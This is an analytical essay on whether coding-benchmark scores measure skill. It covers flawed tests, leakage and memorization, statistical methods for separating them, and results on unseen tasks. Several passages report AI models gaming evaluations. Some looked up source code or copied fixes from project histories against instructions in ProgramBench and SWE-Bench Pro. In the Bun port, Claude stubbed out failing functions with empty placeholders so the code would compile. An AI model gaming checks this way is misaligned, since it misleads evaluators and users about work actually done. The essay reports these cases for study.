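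In four more benchmarks, Ding found that the problem depends on how the tasks are written. At least a third of the tasks were affected when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none were when the designers screened the tasks or wrote them to match the tests. *TestJack* (2026) still found unstated requirements in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of new tasks whose descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed. Those gaps affected scores less, because most of the models that passed the official tests had ignored the unstated requirement.

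*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) found that hints revealing more of the missing names did not consistently help models solve more tasks, and that the best way to choose which names to reveal varied by model and benchmark. A hint can also give away part of the solution.

Another remedy is to loosen the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used language models to flag tasks with overly specific tests. Of the failing patches on flagged tasks, 90% failed only the tests for the new behavior, compared with 51% on unflagged tasks. This would be expected if many of those patches were correct, but a patch that does nothing useful can also leave the rest of a project working. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests to accept other reasonable fixes, then regraded the same patches.

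### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, because stricter tests can add unstated requirements. But a drop of more than 16 points is at least as large as the effect of the faulty tasks that OpenAI found, and in the opposite direction. Strict tests make scores too low, while lenient tests and memory make them too high, so nobody can tell from the 80.9% record alone whether the agent could fix more or fewer of the issues than that.

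The change in rank is less informative than it looks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 254 public submissions to SWE-bench and compared 29 pairs of leading entries on Verified. No pair differed by enough to show which agent was better. Small changes to the tests can easily reorder agents with scores this close.

### Should leaderboards come with audits?

Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Anyone publishing a score would also report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leakage, and how uncertain the result is. They would also report a separate score for any cleaner subset of the tasks.

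SWE-bench Verified shows why this would help. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so others can't see why it found more faulty tasks than Brand and Denain did, or recalculate old scores without the tasks it judged faulty. Ganhotra makes the same complaint about OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

A score on a cleaned subset can also be inaccurate. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 faulty ones. Its score is 80% on the full set and 91% on the other 418. But OpenAI looked for faults only among tasks that o3 often failed. Tasks with lenient tests, which o3 passed easily, would remain in the subset, so the 91% could be too high. To find them, an audit would have to include a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

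Developers already publish a little about their own checks for leakage. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its memorization checks flagged some SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI attached a similar warning to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its private benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's tasks or how it had checked them. Keeping tasks private makes leakage less likely, but outsiders then can't check how hard the tasks are, which languages they use, or whether the tests are fair.

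## How can one evaluation separate all three factors from skill?

SWE-bench Verified can't show how much memorization adds to a score because its tasks are too alike in language, difficulty and age. An evaluation that varied all three on purpose could estimate the effects of difficulty, language and leakage together, and then calculate what the score would be without leakage. No published coding study seems to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it.

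### Choosing the problems and models

Contest problems are a good starting point because they come with dates and difficulty ratings. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a Codeforces problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who would have a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. The rating therefore reflects how people did before solutions spread online, and it doesn't depend on language models except where contestants cheat with AI.

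Each problem then needs a version in every language, with the same tests, as in the LeetCode comparison by Gu and colleagues. Some of the 2,707 LeetCode problems in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), an evaluation of open models, were not available in every language. The language comparison should exclude these problems. Otherwise, the averages for different languages will cover different problems.

The models need different cutoffs. Suppose that model A's is October 2023 and model B's is October 2024:

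| Problem published | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | May have seen solutions | May have seen solutions |
| October 2023 to October 2024 | New | May have seen solutions |
| After October 2024 | New | New |

B's scores alone can't separate leaked solutions from difficulty drift, because the problems from before its cutoff are also the older ones. A difference-in-differences estimate can use A as the comparison model, because only B could have seen solutions to the problems from the middle year. If B memorized some of them, its lead over A should be larger on those problems than on later ones.

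This assumes that B's lead would otherwise have stayed the same. Zhang and Stadie suggest checking for a trend in that lead among problems new to both models. If B's lead shrinks by half a point a month on those problems, and the average dates of the two groups of problems are ten months apart, the trend alone would produce five points of apparent leakage.

The models should also be similar in ability, which is hard to arrange because newer models tend to be better and more exposed to the questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* looked for leakage in results from 12 models on 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. A larger collection of 69 models had only a few that were too old to have seen them, and those models were weak. The estimated effect on one mathematics benchmark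 was positive or negative depending on how the researchers weighted the questions. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released in the middle of the range of training cutoffs, with models of similar ability on both sides of its release date.

Publication dates are little help in detecting leakage if every problem is older than every model's cutoff. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found almost no correlation (−0.069) between the year of a SWE-bench Verified fix and how many of the top ten entries solved the task. But the newer fixes were also public before the cutoffs, so they could have leaked too, and the weak correlation is not evidence against leakage.

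### The equation

An evaluator can then fit one equation to all the results:

log-odds of success = θ − b − λ + βE

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of success, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%.

θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, as in item response theory. λ is the penalty for the language. It is 0 for Python, and positive for a language in which models do worse on the same problems.

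βE is the bonus from leakage. E measures task exposure as the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of public solutions in that language from before the model's cutoff. β is the amount that each unit of E adds. A problem published after the cutoff has no earlier solutions, so E is 0 and the bonus disappears. The evaluator could also add a fixed bonus for every problem from before the cutoff, in case the search missed some solutions.

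A rating captures only part of a problem's difficulty, so b should combine the effect of the rating with an adjustment for each problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating such adjustments as random draws from a larger population, because researchers want to generalize to other problems. It treats the models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them on purpose.

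Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, demonstrate the method for NIST, the US standards agency, using 22 language models and three benchmarks outside coding. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the wider population, the mixed model gave narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it required more assumptions. On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, which is a good reason to include the adjustment for each problem.

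The equation is still too simple in places. It gives every model the same penalty for a language, although OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B did far worse in Rust than in Python while GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well in both languages. It also assumes that a given number of leaked solutions adds the same amount to the log-odds of easy and hard problems, although Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4's performance fell most on easy problems published after its cutoff. Extra terms can account for these differences but require more data.

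### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has an ability of 1. Easy problems have a difficulty of 0 and hard ones 2. The penalty is 0 for a common language and 1 for a rare one, and β is 0.5. Each old problem has 999 public solutions in the common language, so E is 3 and the bonus is 1.5. It has nine in the rare language, so E is 1 and the bonus is 0.5.

For an old, hard problem in the common language, the log-odds are 1 − 2 − 0 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance of success. For a new, hard problem in the same language, they are −1, which is a 27% chance. The last three columns below show how many of the benchmark's 100 tasks are of each kind, and the mix of work that a company needs done.

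| Kind of problem | Solved if new | Solved if old | New tasks in benchmark | Old tasks in benchmark | Company's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, common language | 73% | 92% | 10 | 50 | 25% |
| Easy, rare language | 50% | 62% | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| Hard, common language | 27% | 62% | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Hard, rare language | 12% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 25% |

The model's expected score on the benchmark is 73.7%. If the bonus is set to zero, so that the model solves old problems at the same rate as new ones, the score falls to 56.2%. Also weighting the four kinds of task equally, as in the company's work, lowers it to 40.5%, which is 33 points below the raw average. This last figure is a standardized score, the score the equation predicts for a stated mix of tasks.

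Removing the bonus lowers the score by 17.5 points, which is the inflation on the benchmark's own problems. The other 15.7 points arise because the benchmark has too many easy problems in a common language. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the mix of problems were changed first, with the same share of old problems within each kind, 19.7 points would come from the mix and 13.6 from leakage. The final score is 40.5% in either order.

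In a real evaluation the coefficients would be estimates, so the standardized score would need a margin of error too. Evaluators could estimate it by drawing many random samples of the problems, refitting the equation to each and measuring how much the score varies.

### Whose mix of tasks?

Every average score depends on the mix of tasks, even if nobody chose that mix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, compared the spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks, including coding ones, with an even spread from the easiest question to the hardest. In ten of them, questions would have to shift in difficulty by an average of at least 10% of the full range to match the even spread.

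They also prove a limit on how much a mismatch between the benchmark's difficulty mix and the intended one can distort a comparison between two models. Suppose one model's lead changes with difficulty at a rate of at most 40 points over the full range, and matching the intended mix would require shifting the questions' difficulty by an average of 10% of that range. The lead on the benchmark can then differ from the lead under the intended mix by at most 0.10 × 40 = 4 points. If the lead under the intended mix is more than 4 points, the benchmark will rank the two models correctly.

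Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread of task difficulty when the evaluator doesn't know what mix of tasks matters. They prove this gives the best guarantee when a difference between models could lie anywhere on the difficulty scale. But difficulty has no natural unit, and a spread that is even on one scale is uneven on another. A company that knows what work it needs done should match the mix to that work instead, and anyone publishing a standardized score should state the mix so that others can change it.

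### What not to control for

Adding more variables to the equation can make the estimate of leakage worse. The main danger is a variable that leakage itself affects.

Human completion rates are an example, because people can copy posted solutions too. Suppose two problems are equally hard, but solutions to the first are widely posted online. People finish the first 70% of the time and the second 50%, and a model also does better on the first. If the equation uses completion rates to measure difficulty, it will wrongly attribute part of the model's advantage to the first problem being easier. LeetCode's acceptance rates, which *Beyond Pass Rate* uses to measure difficulty, have this weakness because they include submissions made long after publication, so contest results are safer.

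Difficulty estimates based on models' results can hide leakage completely. Suppose a problem has a true difficulty of 2, but leaked solutions add 1.5 to the log-odds of success for every model used to estimate it. The estimated difficulty will be 0.5. If leakage helps another model by the same amount, its results will match those expected on a problem with a difficulty of 0.5, and the estimated effect of leakage will be zero. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' results without a term for leakage, so their estimates could hide it in this way.

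Estimating difficulty and leakage together is less risky, provided that some of the models can't have seen the problem, because their results help show how hard it is without leakage. Ability estimates need similar care. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* estimated each model's ability from all the benchmarks except the one under study, so that leaked answers to that benchmark could not raise the estimate.

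The equation should also leave out the length of a model's reasoning and the number of compile errors. A model that has memorized a solution may produce shorter reasoning and fewer compile errors, so adjusting for either would remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

### Correlated predictors

Easy problems, old problems and problems in popular languages all tend to have more public solutions. If the predictors are correlated, the equation can fit the results well without showing which of them matters.

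In an ordinary linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). If difficulty and exposure had a correlation of 0.9, the evaluator would need about 5.3 times as many problems to offset the increase in variance. Logistic regression behaves similarly. The evaluator can at least see the problem in the wide margins of error, whereas the SHAP shares in the Barbero Jiménez study divided the credit between correlated features and gave no margin of error.

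It is better to reduce the correlation among the factors when choosing the problems. At each difficulty rating, the evaluator can include some problems with many public solutions and some with few. Posing every problem in every language prevents difficulty from correlating with language.

### Counting problems, not attempts

Posing 200 problems in five languages gives 1,000 results, but less information than 1,000 separate problems would, because a model that misunderstands a problem in Python will probably misunderstand it in Java too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results from the same group.

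Miller's example is a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while the clustered formula gave 1.62. The 2,500 results were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones.

Even separate problems are expensive to collect in sufficient numbers. Suppose a model solves 70% of older problems and 65% of newer ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems needed on each side is:

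n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

By the count in *LeetCodeDataset*, LeetCode would take almost four years to publish that many new problems. Adding old ones can't make up for the shortage. Even with unlimited old problems, an evaluator who had one year's 350 new ones could reliably detect only drops of about seven points or more.

Comparing two models takes fewer problems when both attempt the same ones, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between their scores on each problem is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. That is roughly half the variance with separate sets of problems. Distinguishing a model with 70% accuracy from one with 65% would then take about 690 shared problems.

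Running each model several times on each problem also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the results by question reduces this to eight points, and pairing plus averaging over many attempts reduces it to between two and four. Extra attempts don't reduce the randomness from the benchmark's selection of problems.

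Pairing also helps with language, since the same problem can appear in both Python and Rust. It helps less with leakage because the old and new problems are different. Suppose the evaluator compares B's lead over A on middle-year problems with its lead on later ones. Each lead has a variance of about 0.22 per problem by Wang's rule. With one attempt per problem, detecting five points of leakage would take (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.22 + 0.22) / 0.05², or about 1,380, problems from each period.

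The problems must also be hard enough that the models fail some of them. In *PerfArena*, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of 99 LeetCode problems posed in seven languages, which leaves about two failures out of 693. That is too few to separate the effects of difficulty, language and publication date.

### What existing studies can separate

*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) varied difficulty and language together on LeetCode. DeepSeek-V3's Python score fell from 71.3% on medium problems to 46.7% on hard ones. Switching to Java on the hard problems lowered it only slightly more, to 45.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini had a larger gap between languages on hard problems, scoring 80% in Python and 74% in Java. The percentages suggest 150 problems at each level, so that gap amounts to nine problems and could be chance. The scores aren't divided by the problems' publication date,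 so leaked solutions could have affected any of them.

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared results by both date and file size, which affects difficulty. It had GPT-4o write changes that programmers had already made to open-source projects. Depending on file size, the model succeeded on 13.6% to 17.4% of changes from before its training cutoff and 6.3% to 14.3% of later ones. The study dates the cutoff to May 2024, when OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI gives October 2023. The study therefore counted changes from the months in between as ones the model might have seen. If leakage caused the decline, this would make the decline look smaller than it was.

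*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a split by difficulty and cutoff. It gave AI agents a question from a published machine-learning paper and had them design and run experiments to rediscover the paper's main finding. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the paper's findings that it recovered. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how many steps it involved, how carefully it had to control for other causes, and how complex the analysis was, without using the agents' scores.

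These are the average scores for two models running in the same agent software, with standard deviations and the number of tasks in brackets:

| Model | Difficulty | Paper from before cutoff | Paper from after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) |
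| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) |

Across all difficulty levels, GPT-5 averages 44.4 on the older papers and 29.6 on the newer ones, a drop of 14.8 points. But six of its 18 older tasks were easy, compared with one of its 12 newer ones. Giving the three difficulty levels equal weight reduces the drop to 4.6 points, so most of the apparent effect of the cutoff came from differences in task difficulty.

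The remaining 4.6 points are very uncertain. Only one easy task dates from after GPT-5's cutoff, so its standard deviation of 0.0 doesn't show that the result is precise. If easy tasks vary as much after the cutoff as before it, the margin of error on the 4.6 points is about 15 points either way. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on older papers, and they acknowledge that such small groups can't rule out contamination.

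The study puts o4-mini's training cutoff in June 2024 and GPT-5's in September 2024. The counts in the table imply that nine of the 30 papers appeared between those dates, so GPT-5 could have seen them in training and o4-mini could not. Comparing GPT-5's lead on those nine papers with its lead on the 12 that were new to both models would separate leakage from difficulty drift, but with so few tasks only a very large effect would be detectable.

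## How well do models do on programming work they cannot have seen?

Evaluators can avoid much of this statistical work by giving models tasks whose solutions have never been public. These tasks differ in how much is new to the model. Programming contest problems are new but follow a familiar style. A new change request for an open-source project has no published solution, but the model has probably trained on the project's code. When the task involves a company's private software, the code is also new to the model.

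### New contest problems and record-breaking programs

The problems of the ICPC World Finals, the championship for university programming teams, stay secret until the contest begins. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, and the best university team solved 11. The judges chose the problems to challenge people, not because models failed them. Both systems could try several programs before submitting one, so these are not pass@1 scores. The contest also allows only a few common languages. Still, GPT-4 failed all ten of the new, easy Codeforces problems that Horace He gave it in 2023, whereas the best models can now solve new contest problems that are far harder.

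Even on an old puzzle, a model cannot have copied its solution if it beats every published one. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) is based on a puzzle game in which players program 12 tiny processors that each hold up to 15 lines of code. Players have competed for a decade to use the fewest processors, instructions and cycles (steps of running time), and their public leaderboard records the best trade-offs among the three.

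Wincon gave 16 models the game and its manual but not the leaderboard. Between them, the models found 133 new best trade-offs on 18 of the 55 puzzles, including three record cycle counts. The models may have trained on players' solutions and adapted them, but they could not have copied programs that beat everything on the leaderboard. Players improved on most of the new programs within days.

The game has its own small language, and there can be little public code written in it. The models still did much better in it than in the esoteric languages that Sharma and Chopra tested. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but it probably helped that the models had the manual and 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle to improve a program.

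### New requests in public projects

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests larger changes, using 100 tasks that engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The engineers knew the projects well, wrote their own solutions, and could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Most tasks start from a version of the project from August or September 2026, and 76 remain private. The models worked offline and couldn't see later versions of the code.

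Only the request and its solution are new. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects' existing code is probably in the training data.

They also gave partial credit. Each task has a list of checks, typically ten, with weights that add up to 100%. Failing an essential check caps the score, for example at 60%, and breaking certain rules, such as the one against editing the project's own tests, can reduce it to zero. Each model attempted each task five times:

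| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
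| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The closest equivalent to pass@1, the measure most other benchmarks use, is the share of attempts that earn full credit. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 27%, not 67%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra in the average score could be due to chance.

Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks to be hard for current models, so neither figure is a general success rate. The tasks are also large, with a typical reference solution changing 471 lines, while the fixes for most SWE-bench Verified tasks average between 5 and 14. GPT-6 Astra could therefore score near-perfectly on LeetCode and 23.4% here even if no LeetCode solutions had leaked.

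Another benchmark, DeepSWE, shows how much the choice of tasks matters. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes it as 113 original tasks from 91 projects in five languages, with new solutions that the projects never adopted. DeepSWE grades each task as pass or fail. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite scores between 71.4% and 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models earned full credit on between 3.0% and 26.6% of attempts. The solutions were new in both benchmarks, so leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the gap. It must come mostly from differences in task difficulty, the strictness of the grading and the software that ran the models. Someone who compared only ExpertCrowd-SWE with an old benchmark could easily mistake a gap of this size for the effect of memorization.

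### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test in which the codebase is new to the models too. Specific Labs licensed private code from companies and built ten tasks from problems their engineers work on. The tasks involve languages such as TypeScript, Python and Go.

In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices. The agent has to work out which businesses set their own tax rate, which use an outside tax service and which charge no tax. It also has to exempt certain customers and report completed sales to the tax service.

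Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving the tasks in 38.8% of attempts, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%, a difference of four attempts out of 80. Both ran in their developers' own coding tools and attempted each task eight times.

Ten tasks are too few to measure either model precisely. The margin of error on 38.8% would be about 11 points if the 80 attempts were independent, and about 30 points if the eight attempts at each task always had the same result.

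The scores also don't show how much unfamiliar code lowers performance. The tasks depend on company rules and often involve several services, which would make them difficult in a public project too. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity would require a comparison with public tasks of similar size and difficulty. Specific Labs designed and ran the test itself, and the ten tasks came from companies it selected, so they are not a random sample of company work.

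### Rebuilding programs that models have probably seen

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild 200 open-source programs, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The programs include SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. Their source code is public and was probably in the models' training data, but the agents got only the documentation and a copy of each program that they could run but not read. They had no internet access and could write the new version in any language.

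Hidden tests, typically 770 per program, compared the new version's behavior with the original's. When the study came out in May 2026, none of the nine models had passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for six of the 200 programs. The study did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

Ofir Press (2026), one of the researchers, cited low scores like these to argue against the claim that public benchmarks are invalid. Press reasoned that models can't have memorized the answers to SWE-bench and ProgramBench, because they score close to zero on both at first.

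Vetto builds tasks like these, and its *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces 50 of them, makes the related argument that a model may have seen a program's code and still be unable to work back from the program's behavior to that code. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer "B is A", but does not offer the analogy as proof.

The ProgramBench scores support the claim that models can't recite large programs from memory. The typical original program has 8,635 lines, and a rebuilt version fails if it gets even one test wrong, so a model could remember much of the program and still score zero. But the scores don't show that memory is useless for a five-line fix. Gemini 3 Flash recalled one such fix in SWE-bench Verified from the task's ID alone. A low first score is also weak evidence about later models, which may have seen more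 copies of the answers.

Yang and colleagues tested for recall more directly by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original's, which should have lowered the scores of models that relied on memorized code. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The test is inconclusive because a model can translate memorized code, and because the rule led many models to use Python, which may have suited them better.

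The rebuilt programs also look quite different from the originals. Those that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines and three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. A model reproducing the original code from memory would probably have kept more of its structure.

Some models looked up the answer when they could. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four models, giving them internet access and telling them not to cheat. For three of the four, a panel of AI judges flagged cheating on between 20% and 36% of the tasks, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain.

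### How broken tasks can hide skill

A score can also be too low because some tasks are unfair. A recent example is SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the 731 public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

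OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation in July. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code to see whether a programmer could reasonably have inferred a missing requirement. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken.

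Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and together identified 249 as broken. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions were misleading. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

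OpenAI didn't calculate a maximum score, but a simple one follows if a model solves every sound task and no broken ones:

| Estimate | Broken tasks | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| LessWrong post | 15% to 24% | 76% to 85% |

If the maximum were 70%, a model that scored 60% by solving only sound tasks would have solved 86% of those tasks, so its official score would greatly understate its skill.

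But the best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, which is above both limits based on OpenAI's audit. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Weak tests, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, explain some of these passes. If a model could pass all of those tasks too, the engineers' limit would rise from 65.9% to 75.3%, still five points below the best score.

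A model could pass the remaining broken tasks by guessing the unstated details, remembering them from training, or finding the original fix during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

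Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The model had therefore looked up fixes for about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. Without help, it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Cursor has a competing model, though that model's score also fell.

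Engineers later repaired tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which also includes measures to block the exploits that its developers observed.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Models have also completed very large programming projects outside benchmarks. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

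Sumner ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at a time, which cost about $165,000. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Once the files were written, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. The copies divided these among themselves, then worked through the failing tests.

No Rust version existed for the model to memorize, but it had the complete Zig program to work from. That program already settled the structure and algorithms, which agents in ProgramBench had to work out from a program's behavior. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version. A full run made more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed the tests on every platform.

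Sumner also supervised the work closely. At one point, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing copies must reject such workarounds.

The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards), all since fixed. In one, Claude placed a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of the finished program, so the step ran during development but was missing from the version users received.

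Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the project favorably. Some outside evidence supports his statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, now runs on the Rust version of Bun. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release. Still, one successful project doesn't show how often similar attempts fail.

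### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own employees' work and got a much less favorable result. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

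*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects on other work. They don't show that coding scores are too high, because most of this work isn't programming. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and real work, including that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for a particular test, much as schools prepare students for the SAT.

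Ease of checking also helps explain how a model can translate half a million lines of code and still fall short on a brief research article. Suppose a model gets each part of a job right 90% of the time. If it translates Bun's 1,448 Zig files, it will get about 145 wrong. If the tests identify those files and the model fixes 90% of them, about 14 will remain, and another round will leave one or two.

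An article has no such tests. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each part of an article right, the chance that it gets all ten parts of a ten-part article right the first time is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Someone with good judgment has to notice which parts are wrong, and Epoch was partly testing that judgment. In the Bun project, much of it came from the tests and Sumner.

On the new, difficult programming tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its attempts, but it did so at least once in five attempts on 47 of the 100 tasks. A team that could reliably recognize a correct solution would therefore get one for nearly half the tasks by running the model five times, compared with about a quarter if it had to accept the first attempt.
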